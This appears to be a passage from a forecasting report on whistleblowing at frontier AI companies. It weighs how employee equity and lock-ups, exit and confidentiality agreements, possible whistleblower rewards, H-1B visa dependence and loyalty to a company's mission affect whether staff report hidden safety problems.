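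Cameron reported that option holders have to pay an average of $2.91 a share. Subtracting that cost lowers the average to about $42.9 million. The average for current staff could be even lower because former employees may hold some of the options. However, the calculation leaves out shares that employees already own.

The mean is also far above what a typical employee has. Cameron relayed estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 hold more than $100 million. If so, the median is around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The median is therefore a better starting point for forecasting how a typical Anthropic employee would weigh whether to report.

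These sums are far larger than the engineers' median pay of $557,000 a year, partly because pay figures normally include shares at their value when granted and exclude the later rise in price.

Most of this wealth is still subject to a lock-up, a period after a listing in which insiders cannot sell. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day. They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. More shares become available after each later earnings report until the lock-up ends, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

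If these percentages apply to vested shares, the researcher in the example could have sold $375,000 of stock on the first day and could sell another $1.3 million after the results. That money would pay for a good lawyer and several years without work. However, the listing does not remove the risk of losing the unvested $6.25 million.

A stock market listing also makes a whistleblower's financial loss easier to prove. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court might treat the value of an unlisted company's shares as speculative when assessing that loss. Anthropic's shares now have a public price, and its staff have gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reports of shareholder fraud.

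Even after a lock-up ends, an employee who knows about a hidden danger may be unable to sell their shares. Insider-trading law generally forbids employees to sell on the basis of important information that investors don't have. Standard prospectus wording, such as Cooley's *shares eligible for future sale*, also makes sales subject to the company's insider-trading policy. If a researcher knew that managers had concealed a test result, selling first and reporting afterwards could be a crime. Sales scheduled before the researcher learned of the problem could usually continue. The end of a lock-up therefore most helps employees who sell before they discover a problem.

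OpenAI's staff are in a different position because the company is still unlisted. Its chief executive called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Meanwhile, it was raising a reported $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In September it had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

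Until then, OpenAI's staff depend on tender offers. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. *IPO前再套现* (李), published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI completed another tender of about $7 billion in August, which valued the company at $852 billion. Sellers therefore received about a third less than the company's later target valuation would imply.

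Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Anthropic calculation for OpenAI, because its draft prospectus is confidential. The August tender comes to about $1.1 million for each of the roughly 6,300 employees OpenAI probably had by then. That is only a rough guide to what employees own, since former staff also took part and most people probably kept some of their shares.

| Company | Listing | How staff can sell vested shares |
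|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | 10% on the first day, another 35% after the 2026 results, the rest in stages |
| OpenAI | Expected in the first half of 2027 | Tender offers run by the company |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Parent companies listed for many years | On the open market, subject to insider-trading rules |
| xAI | Parent company SpaceX listed in June 2026 | On the open market once SpaceX's lock-up allows |

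Of the five companies, control over tender offers is therefore an important source of leverage only at OpenAI, and it will matter much less there after a listing. A forecast for 2027 should treat the periods before and after the listing separately.

### Whether shares keep people quiet

The most relevant study is by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, who examined companies accused of misreporting their finances. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations.

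One explanation is that options discourage employees from speaking up, whether or not managers intend them to. But the same pattern could appear if options had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that misreport, half are growing and half are shrinking. Employees make allegations at 10% of the growing companies and 30% of the shrinking ones, regardless of options. If 40 of the growing companies but only ten of the shrinking ones grant many options, allegations will arise at 14% of those that grant many options and 26% of the others. Researchers can adjust for growth, but factors such as morale or trust in managers are much harder to adjust for.

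Even if stock options discourage employees from reporting accounting fraud, they may not have the same effect on reports of dangerous models. Accounting fraud directly inflates the share price, so exposing it almost always costs shareholders money. Exposing a dangerous model may not cost them money if investors take the danger as a sign of how capable the model is or expect the company to fix it.

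Companies commonly set an option's exercise price at the share price on the day of the grant. If an employee can buy at $80 and the shares trade at $88.30, a 10% fall in the share price eliminates the profit from exercising the option that day. For an Anthropic employee who can buy at $2.91, the same fall removes about 10% of the profit. When the share price falls, Anthropic's early staff therefore lose a much smaller proportion of their profit than people with newly granted options do, although they may lose more in dollars.

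The press disclosures from March 2025 to February 2026 allow a crude check of whether illiquid shares deter whistleblowing. Google and Meta had listed shares throughout that year, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not. Five of the seven clear whistleblowing cases came from the three unlisted companies, which is the opposite of what we would expect if illiquid shares were the main deterrent. Seven cases are too few to settle the question, and the companies differ in many other ways.

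The largest group of sources in those cases, xAI's annotation workers, probably held little or no equity, which does fit the idea that equity discourages reporting. But they also saw an especially shocking kind of harm, so their lack of shares may have had nothing to do with their decision to speak up.

A forecaster should adjust for equity only when the starting rate comes from people without it. Federal employees and nuclear workers rarely stand to lose millions of dollars in shares, so their reporting rates are probably too high to apply to senior AI staff. As a judgement, lowering those rates by 10% to 40% seems reasonable for a report that would hurt the share price, and by up to 20% for one that wouldn't. The rate of press disclosures at AI companies needs no adjustment, because those employees already had shares to lose.

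### OpenAI's exit terms

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the terms. This was a more severe threat than the loss of unvested shares.

According to AIWI, the agreement contained broad confidentiality terms and a non-disparagement clause, which forbade public criticism of OpenAI for life. Signatories could not even reveal that the agreement existed. The company appears to have used this threat since 2017.

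Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that he had refused to sign in a comment on the online forum LessWrong on 11 May 2024, and said the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention". Refusing the exit agreement left him free to express opinions, but the confidentiality agreement from when he joined still barred him from disclosing the company's secrets.

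He did not lose the money in the end. Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI then said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the clawback provisions, but Vox reported that OpenAI's senior leadership, including Altman, had approved them.

Kokotajlo believed most of his family's wealth was at stake when he made his decision. He kept his equity, so a list of actual losses would make the decision look as if it cost him nothing. A forecaster should record what a whistleblower expected to lose as well as what they lost, since only the expected loss could have affected the decision.

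The number of people who signed better indicates how well the threat worked. AIWI cites a LessWrong post that put the number at over 500. If Kokotajlo was the only person to refuse, about 0.2% of departing employees refused, with a 95% range from almost zero to 1.1%. Others may have refused without telling anyone. Many of those who signed probably didn't want to criticise OpenAI, so the figure doesn't show how many would-be critics the agreement silenced.

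The episode does show how long a large group can keep a secret. Hundreds of people knew the terms, which had apparently been in use for up to seven years before they became public. If those people had known for two years on average, that would be one disclosure in about 1,000 person-years of knowing the secret, or about a 0.1% chance per year that each person would reveal it. In the earlier example, each of the forty informed employees had a 0.3% chance of going to a journalist, which may be too high for people who face a threat like this one.

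OpenAI's exit agreements were aimed at former employees. These insiders otherwise have the least to fear from speaking out because they cannot lose their jobs, and most former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter gave their names. A threat to their vested equity removes much of that safety.

OpenAI has since dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Only five people have publicly confirmed their release, according to AIWI. The others may see no reason to announce it, but some may not realise they are free to speak.

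Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements too. In July 2024 a co-founder said the company had begun removing them and would not enforce the existing ones. No AI-specific federal law stops a company from reintroducing such terms. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the proposed federal bills would cover equity clawbacks, and they recommend adding a sentence that names clawbacks as a form of retaliation.

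### Agreements that work without enforcement

The GAO found in March 2026 that confidentiality agreements can discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. An insider who consults a lawyer may learn that an agreement can't be enforced, but many people will give up before they consult one.

Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that limited employers' use of these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. After the laws took effect, workers posted more negative information about their employers on Glassdoor, a site for anonymous company reviews.

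This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies that chose different contracts, because legislators imposed the change. The effect probably has the same direction among AI staff, but not the same size, since posting an anonymous review takes a few minutes and carries little risk. The laws also dealt with unlawful conduct such as harassment, while many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve legal conduct.

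Companies' own promises may matter less. AIWI reports that the Future of Life Institute scored companies on whether they state that their agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic received ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta and xAI zero. Yet Meta and xAI accounted for five of the seven clear press disclosures, so a low score is not a good reason to forecast fewer disclosures.

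Financial regulators have done more than most to stop companies from using agreements to silence whistleblowers. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. A company can break the rule by imposing an agreement that would do this, even if it never enforces the agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty.

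That penalty is a poor guide to what an AI company might pay for silencing its staff, because the case concerned agreements between a J.P. Morgan business and its clients. It would also be trivial for OpenAI, at about 0.0014% of a $1.25 trillion valuation. The rule may do more good by leading companies' lawyers to add a sentence telling employees they can go to the SEC.

The rule applies to unlisted companies, so OpenAI whistleblowers could use it in their 2024 complaint about the company's agreements. AIWI found no public record of any direct action on that complaint. The rule would not help a researcher who wanted to speak to a journalist or report a danger that involved no possible violation of securities law.

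### How large a reward would have to be

A reward could offset some of what an insider stands to lose. Let A be the award, q the chance of receiving it, L the loss from retaliation and r the extra risk of suffering that loss because of the report. If money were the only consideration, reporting would break even when

q × A = r × L

SB 53 lets California's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The act doesn't pay whistleblowers. If it gave them 30% of the penalty, the top of the SEC's range, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000. With a 10% chance of payment, that award would have an expected value of $30,000, enough to offset a 1.5% risk of losing $2 million. With the same chance of payment, offsetting a 50% risk of that loss would take a $10 million award, which would require a penalty of about $33 million.

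The table repeats this calculation for other people. The contractor's pay is an assumption, and the last row is based on the unrealistic assumption that someone could lose the entire average holding at Anthropic.

| Possible loss | Risk that the $300,000 award would offset | Award needed at a 50% risk | Sanction needed to pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (a contractor's pay for a year) | 37.5% | $400,000 | $1.3 million |
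| $2 million (Kokotajlo's equity) | 1.5% | $10 million | $33 million |
| $6.25 million (the researcher's unvested shares) | 0.5% | $31 million | $104 million |
| $44 million (average equity at Anthropic) | 0.07% | $220 million | $733 million |

A modest award could matter a great deal to contractors, such as those who review chatbot conversations, but hardly at all to a typical Anthropic employee.

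A 50% risk is close to the retaliation rate in samples of famous whistleblowers. For an ordinary internal report, the federal survey suggests the risk is about 15%, and much of that retaliation would be milder than dismissal. At a 15% risk of losing $6.25 million, the award would need to be about $9.4 million and the sanction about $31 million.

The assumed 10% chance of payment may well be too high. At 0.3%, the rough lower bound from the SEC's awards, a $300,000 award would have an expected value of about $1,000. An AI programme that copied the SEC's $1 million threshold would pay nothing for a single violation of SB 53, even at the maximum penalty.

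Much larger awards would be possible if penalties grew with a company's revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on developers of general-purpose models, though it doesn't share them with whistleblowers. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. A fine of 3% of that half-year revenue alone would be $489 million, and even a 10% award would be $49 million. A 10% chance of receiving that award would offset a 78% risk of losing the researcher's unvested shares.

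### What the arithmetic leaves out

The break-even formula treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, but losing $2 million hurts a family more the less wealth it has. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. A $2 million loss would have reduced the wealth of Kokotajlo's family from about $2.35 million to $350,000. On that assumption, it would have hurt them about 40 times as much as the same loss would hurt someone with $44 million.

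The same assumption raises the award a less wealthy person needs. For a family in Kokotajlo's position, offsetting a 1.5% risk would take about $770,000 rather than $300,000, and at a 50% risk no realistic award would be enough. The simple calculation therefore overstates how far rewards can offset the risk for people whose wealth is mostly in their employer's shares.

Wealth can also make people independent. An early Anthropic employee who has sold $10 million of stock could lose the rest and still never need to work again. More Anthropic staff may therefore resign after they can sell another 35% of their stock in early 2027, and some may then speak openly. It seems reasonable to raise the forecast of named public dissent from former Anthropic staff by 10% to 50% for the rest of that year. The forecast for reports of hidden facts warrants a smaller increase, or none, because people who leave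 with a fortune still have a duty of confidentiality.

The formula also omits moral motives. Someone who refuses to sign despite expecting a 90% chance of losing $2 million must value being free to speak at $1.8 million or more, assuming each dollar is worth the same to them. A few such people can produce most of the reports in an industry, which is one reason a calculation for the average employee can be badly wrong.

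Money seems to matter even to some whistleblowers with moral motives. Beri and Baker found a financial motive in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. Employees exposed a much larger share of major frauds in health care than in other industries, and health care is where the law entitles some whistleblowers to 15% to 25% of the money recovered.

Some researchers worry that payment displaces moral motives. In a survey experiment, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that small rewards could be counterproductive when people considered the wrongdoing morally offensive. In a laboratory experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, rewards increased whistleblowing and did not displace other motives. Neither experiment involved people with millions of dollars at stake, so they don't settle what AI researchers would do.

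If displacement happens, small awards are the most likely to cause it, because they can make a report look mercenary without covering much of the reporter's loss. An award with an expected value of $30,000 would be small for most Anthropic employees, but not for a contractor. If California introduced such an award, a reasonable forecast is that reports by well-paid researchers would not change and reports by contractors would rise by perhaps 10% to 50%, provided that the law covered contractors and they knew about the award.

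## Visa dependence

Some AI employees who lose their jobs may have to leave the United States as well as forfeit unvested shares, because their right to live there depends on their employer. Many of them hold an H-1B visa, the main US work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. Surveys of federal employees provide the best rates for internal reporting, but nearly all federal employees are citizens. A forecaster who uses those rates therefore has to estimate how many AI staff depend on a visa and how much that deters them from reporting.

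### How many staff depend on an employer to stay

No frontier AI company publishes the number of its employees who depend on visas. The closest official data are the applications that the Labor Department must certify before an employer can petition for an H-1B worker. According to Business Today (2026), citing a Business Insider analysis, Anthropic had 59 certified applications in January to March 2026, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20.

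If Anthropic grew steadily between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it added about 610 people a quarter. Ten applications would be under 2% of that, and 59 would be about 10%. These percentages are rough proxies for the share of new staff on H-1B visas, because some applications never lead to a visa and others extend the stay of people who already work at the company.

A national estimate gives a similar range. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* puts H-1B holders at 4.3% of the US AI workforce. The group, which wants more skilled immigration, identified about 1,000 AI workers among 2024 H-1B recipients, mostly from their job titles, and assumed each stays six years. The resulting total of about 6,000 workers would be 12% of the AI workforce if there are 50,000 AI jobs and 3% if there are 200,000, which is roughly the range of existing estimates.

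The data for Google and Meta are less useful because they cover each company as a whole. Meta had 1,555 approved petitions for initial H-1B employment in fiscal 2025 and Google had 1,050, according to Storyboard18. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026) classed more than 80% of the new positions certified for five large technology companies, including these two, as connected to AI. But 60% of the positions were for software developers, many of whom may never work on a frontier model.

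Studies of where researchers come from produce much higher numbers. All 11 people Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). But an immigrant may be a citizen or a permanent resident. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed a group of Chinese AI researchers and found 87 still at US institutions after six years, 41 of them in companies. Many of them have probably had time to get a green card.

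H-1B holders are therefore perhaps 3% to 12% of US staff. Other staff hold different temporary visas, and researchers are more likely than sales staff to be on a temporary visa. A rough estimate is that 10% to 25% of the people who know about evaluations, incidents or release decisions would lose their right to stay in the US soon after losing their job. At a company of 7,000, 440 to 940 people have this knowledge, so 44 to 235 of them would be in this position. This range could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a company's immigration lawyers could provide an exact count.

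### What happens to a dismissed H-1B worker

Suppose Anthropic dismisses an H-1B researcher on 1 March. The company has to notify the government. The researcher can no longer work, but can normally stay for up to 60 days, until about 30 April, or until their authorised stay expires if that is sooner. Officials can shorten or refuse this grace period. They rarely did so until recently, but refusals are becoming more common, according to Fragomen's *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026). The same rule applies to visa holders who resign, including those who quit in protest.

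To stay in H-1B status, the researcher needs a new employer to file a petition before the grace period ends. *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Shen, 2026) explains that the researcher may be able to start work as soon as the employer files, without waiting for approval. A researcher already counted against the annual H-1B limit doesn't have to enter the visa lottery again.

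On 11 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the grace period, and the rule was still a proposal in mid-November. Under the proposed rule, some workers would be removable from the country as soon as their job ended (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*). Shen, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposes the change, says a prospective employer would often have to wait for a petition, a new visa and the worker's return from abroad.

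The $100,000 H-1B fee matters less for now because a federal judge struck it down in June 2026. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). President Trump, who imposed the fee in September 2025, has nevertheless extended the order to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*). Another court upheld the fee in a case now on appeal, according to the employment law firm Littler.

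Brown Immigration Law's *Stay Permitting Collection of the $100K H-1B Fee Denied by First Circuit* explains that the fee, even when in force, did not apply to a worker who was in valid status when the new employer filed and who stayed in the country until approval. Without a grace period, a dismissed researcher would fall out of status at once, so if the fee were also in force, the next employer might have to pay it as well as wait. A recruiter told Business Insider that top AI companies regard $100,000 as "a rounding error", so the wait would probably deter them more.

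A green card application can remove the deadline, but only once the worker has filed the final form, I-485. The worker may then have a separate right to stay while the application is pending, according to Manifest Law. Applicants born in India or China often wait years before they can file that form, because the law limits how many green cards go to people from any one country. Until then, many of them have a strong reason to stay on good terms with their sponsor. The most accomplished researchers can apply without an employer and often face a shorter queue.

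### Other visas and London

Many prominent researchers hold an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. It has no annual limit, and the $100,000 H-1B fee never applied to it. O-1 holders who lose their jobs get the same 60-day grace period as H-1B holders, but they can't start a new job until the government approves the new employer's petition, whereas H-1B holders can start once the employer files it.

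| Status | Time to stay after losing the job | When a new job can start |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Up to 60 days | When the new employer files a petition |
| O-1 | Up to 60 days | After approval of a new petition |
| US post-study work permit | 90 days of unemployment in total, or 150 with the science and technology extension | Usually at once, if the job fits the degree |
| US permanent resident | No limit | At once |
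| UK Skilled Worker visa | Usually 60 days from the government's notice | After approval of a new application |
| UK Global Talent visa | No limit beyond the visa's own expiry | At once |

Forecasts need no visa adjustment for permanent residents, although some may avoid publicity before they apply for citizenship. Google DeepMind's London staff include British citizens, people on Skilled Worker visas, who depend on a sponsor, and people on Global Talent visas, who don't. Applying the share of American staff who depend on visas to all of DeepMind would probably overstate its visa dependence, since the Global Talent visa is intended for people such as leading AI researchers.

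### The H-1B programme's own whistleblower rule

The H-1B programme's whistleblower rule covers a narrow set of complaints. US immigration law forbids an employer to punish a worker for disclosing what the worker reasonably believes is a violation of the programme's labour conditions, such as paying an H-1B engineer less than the required wage. It also protects workers who cooperate with an investigation into such a violation. The law directs the government to create a way for workers who complain of retaliation to stay in the country and look for another job, if they are otherwise eligible.

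The rule probably wouldn't apply to a researcher who reports that managers hid a dangerous test result, because hiding the result doesn't violate these conditions. It might apply if the researcher had also complained about underpayment and could show that the company retaliated for that complaint.

General retaliation laws such as SB 53 apply regardless of citizenship, but lawsuits under them are too slow to solve the problem of visa dependence. Unless a court quickly orders the company to reinstate a fired researcher, even one with a strong claim may have to leave the country long before receiving compensation.

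### Evidence from immigration enforcement

The closest evidence on immigration status and safety reports comes from a very different workforce. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied Secure Communities, a federal programme that checked the immigration status of people local police had arrested. Because counties joined at different times, the researchers could examine how complaints to government safety regulators changed when enforcement began. At workplaces with Hispanic workers, complaints fell substantially and injuries rose.

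The rise in injuries makes it less likely that complaints fell because workplaces had become safer. Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers probably put less effort into safety once workers were less willing to complain. Workers' silence may therefore change how a company behaves, as well as hiding what it does.

Grittner and Johnson also found that more hazardous workplaces generally produce more complaints, but that the relationship reverses where a larger share of workers are Hispanic. An AI regulator that inspected only the companies it received tips about could similarly overlook a team whose members were afraid to report.

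The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI staff on visas, since in both cases a person who speaks up risks having to leave the country, but its size does not carry over. Many of the affected workers, or members of their families, may have had no legal status, and they feared that contact with any authority could lead to deportation. An H-1B researcher is in the country legally, is mainly at risk if the employer ends the job, and has far more money and more potential employers. On the other hand, the workers in the study, like nuclear workers, had an established safety regulator to complain to.

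### Can AI researchers find a new sponsor in time?

Demand for AI researchers is the best reason to expect visa dependence to have a small effect. A researcher who loses their job in a reorganisation might have several offers within a month. But some of the companies that would make those offers may worry that a researcher who has publicly accused one employer would accuse them next. A safety nonprofit might be keener to hire that researcher, though probably at much lower pay.

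A simple model can estimate the effect of a slower job search. If a new employer needs 20 days to prepare the petition, the worker has 40 of the 60 days to find a job. If offers also arrive at random, with an average wait of *m* days, the chance of not finding a job in that time is e^(−40/*m*).

| Time allowed after dismissal | Average wait of 30 days | Average wait of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | near 100% | near 100% |
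| 60 days | 26% | 51% |
| 180 days | 0.5% | 7% |

The waiting times are assumptions. If whistleblowing doubled the average wait for a new job from 30 to 60 days, the risk of missing the current deadline would roughly double. Abolishing the grace period would matter more, because even a researcher with excellent prospects would need to have a new job lined up before being dismissed.

Visa holders can lower the risk by finding another job or waiting for a green card before reporting. Visa dependence will therefore delay some reports rather than prevent them, although delayed and prevented reports would both count as missing in a one-year forecast.

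Having to leave the United States may also be less of a threat to some researchers than to others. Someone who already plans to move to London has less to lose than someone with children in a Californian school. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the country reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

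### Possible remedies

Beri and Baker suggest granting international AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help law enforcement. The suggestion is mainly aimed at informants abroad, such as someone in the chip industry who knows about export control violations, and it suits that purpose fairly well. It would do much less for an H-1B researcher in San Francisco. A law enforcement agency has to request the visa, and a company that hid a test result might have committed no crime. The law also allows only 200 S visas a year for informants on organised crime and 50 for informants on terrorism. Congress would have to create a new category for the idea to work for such researchers.

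An existing work permit for "compelling circumstances" may be more useful. Some people with an approved green card petition can apply for it while they wait in the queue, and government guidance has listed employer retaliation as a possible ground. It would not help a recent recruit whose employer has not yet sponsored a green card.

The government could also use deferred action, a decision not to deport someone for a set period. But *Clarification of Discretionary Employment Authorization for Certain Aliens*, a June 2026 proposal from the immigration agency USCIS, would limit work permits for people with this status. A whistleblower who could stay but not work would still have to live on savings.

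A longer grace period for anyone who makes a protected report would address the deadline directly. In the model, extending the period to 180 days cuts the risk for a researcher with a 60-day average wait from 51% to 7%. Opponents could reasonably object that people who expect dismissal would file weak reports to gain time. Granting the extension only once, and only to people who reported to an official before their dismissal, would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

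### How much to adjust

If *v* is the share of informed staff who depend on a visa and *d* is the proportion by which dependence lowers their reporting, total reporting falls by *v* × *d*. With *v* at 10% to 25%, the effect on the whole group is small even if the effect on each visa holder is large.

For internal reports, a reasonable guess for *d* is 10% to 30%, which lowers the forecast by 1% to 8%. Reports to a regulator are more likely to provoke a dismissal, so a reasonable guess is 30% to 70%, which lowers the forecast by 3% to 18%. If DHS abolishes the grace period, the upper half of each range becomes more plausible. As with equity, the rate of press disclosures at AI companies needs no adjustment.

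The adjustment should be larger for a group with many visa holders. In the earlier example, forty employees who each had a 0.5% chance of going to a regulator gave an 18% chance of at least one report. If depending on a visa halves an employee's chance of reporting, the 18% falls to 16% when ten of the forty depend on one and to 12% when thirty do.

Visa dependence and unvested shares both deter people from reporting through fear of dismissal, so applying both adjustments in full may double-count some of the deterrent effect. The values of *d* are judgements, since no known study measures how visa status affects reporting among AI staff.

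## Loyalty to the company's mission

Law, shares and visas affect what an insider could lose by reporting, while loyalty affects whether they think reporting is right. Many people join frontier AI companies partly for the company's stated mission. Anthropic tells applicants that "the mission is what we're all here for", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the company's job interviews.

Suppose an Anthropic researcher learns that managers have hidden a dangerous test result. Loyalty to colleagues is a reason to keep quiet, because a report could get them into trouble, while loyalty to the mission of making AI safe is a reason to report. But a researcher who thinks the mission depends on Anthropic staying ahead of less careful rivals may keep quiet to protect the company.

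### Leaving, speaking up and staying loyal

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave or complain. In his account, loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives them more reason to complain first, so loyal employees won't necessarily stay silent. Managers also take a complaint more seriously if they know the person could leave.

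Hirschman also warned that the people who care most about quality, and would have complained loudest, are often the first to leave. In the earlier example, there was an 18% chance that at least one of forty employees would go to a regulator. The forecast is the same if ten of them have a 2% chance each and the other thirty would never do it. But if five of those ten had resigned in protest before the test, the chance would fall to about 10%. A wave of principled resignations could therefore increase public dissent this year but reduce whistleblowing next year.

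### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether people who put fairness above loyalty are more willing to report wrongdoing. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In three of the five studies, participants first wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty.

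| Study | Participants | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | Stated willingness to report seven offences, from stealing a $1 tip to murder | Correlation of 0.28 with valuing fairness over loyalty |
| 2a | 142 | The same, after the essay | 4.98 after fairness essays, 4.47 after loyalty essays, on a 7-point scale (d = 0.47) |
| 2b | 151 | The same, with the essay presented as a separate study | 4.67 and 4.30 (d = 0.36) |
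| 3 | 135 | Reasons for a real past decision, rated out of 10 | Those who reported: fairness 8.0, loyalty 4.7. Those who didn't: fairness 4.5, loyalty 7.6 |
| 4 | 157 | Reporting another worker's poor work, after the essay | 4.36 and 3.72 on a 7-point scale (d = 0.37) |

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores. With a *d* of 0.37, a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the loyalty group about 60% of the time.

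Only Study 4 measured behaviour. Participants saw work that a previous worker had supposedly done badly, then said whether that person had broken any rules and whether the researchers should block them from future studies. The previous worker didn't exist, and the participants lost nothing by reporting. Study 3 concerned real decisions, but people explained them afterwards and may have picked the more flattering reason.

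The essays mattered most when the wrongdoer was close to the participant. In Study 2a, average willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after fairness essays and 3.56 after loyalty essays. For a stranger, the scores were almost identical, at 5.48 and 5.37. An AI researcher may therefore feel the conflict much more strongly when a report would harm a teammate than when it would harm an executive they have never met.

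Loyalty can also extend beyond the workplace. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as loyalty to society as a whole. In three studies with 929 participants, van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) found that thinking more abstractly increased whistleblowing, particularly when people were thinking about loyalty. They reason that a report usually benefits a more distant and general group than the one it harms. AI safety researchers often think about humanity as a whole, which could make them more willing than most workers to report a colleague.

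### What federal employees did

The best evidence on actual reporting comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees, described earlier. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) reanalysed its 42,020 responses. It counted 1,764 witnesses who had told someone able to act, 1,312 who had told nobody, and 601 who had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or an unspecified recipient. By this count, 48% of witnesses told someone able to act, near the top of the earlier guess of 40% to 50%.

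Dungan and colleagues then compared the people who reported with those who told nobody, using 14 possible predictors at once. "Concern for others" had the largest effect. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32, while each extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, multiplied them by 0.88. In this comparison, 57% of people reported. One more point of concern for others would raise that share to 64%, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to 54%.

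The questions behind these two scores fit the AI case better than the scores' names suggest. The loyalty questions covered worries such as harming the agency's reputation, getting someone into trouble or seeming disloyal. The "concern for others" questions covered the importance of public service, and one was about whether respondents would make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". This is close to commitment to a mission, and higher "concern for others" scores were associated with more reporting.

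Both results are correlations, and people answered after they had decided whether to report. Someone who had reported might describe themselves as more public-spirited as a result. The loyalty effect also became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

Fear of reprisal predicted whether these witnesses said they would report, but not whether they had reported. This is a reason to keep the adjustments for equity and visas modest, although federal employees usually have less to lose than frontier AI employees.

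A smaller study of 150 US workers, based only on hypothetical reports, found that loyalty and concern for others were the only significant predictors. But when the workers ranked the 14 factors by importance, they put concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh, well behind fear of reprisal. So a survey that asks AI staff what would stop them from reporting will probably understate the role of loyalty.

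### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on training AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

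If Coxon is right about Anthropic, its staff know about the danger and care about it, but keep working because they think stopping would hand the lead to someone worse. Training them to recognise risks would do little to change that, since they already recognise them.

In a 9 September interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later. His resignation therefore counts as public dissent. It was costly because he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. But the short stay may also have made leaving easier, since he had less time to form ties there.

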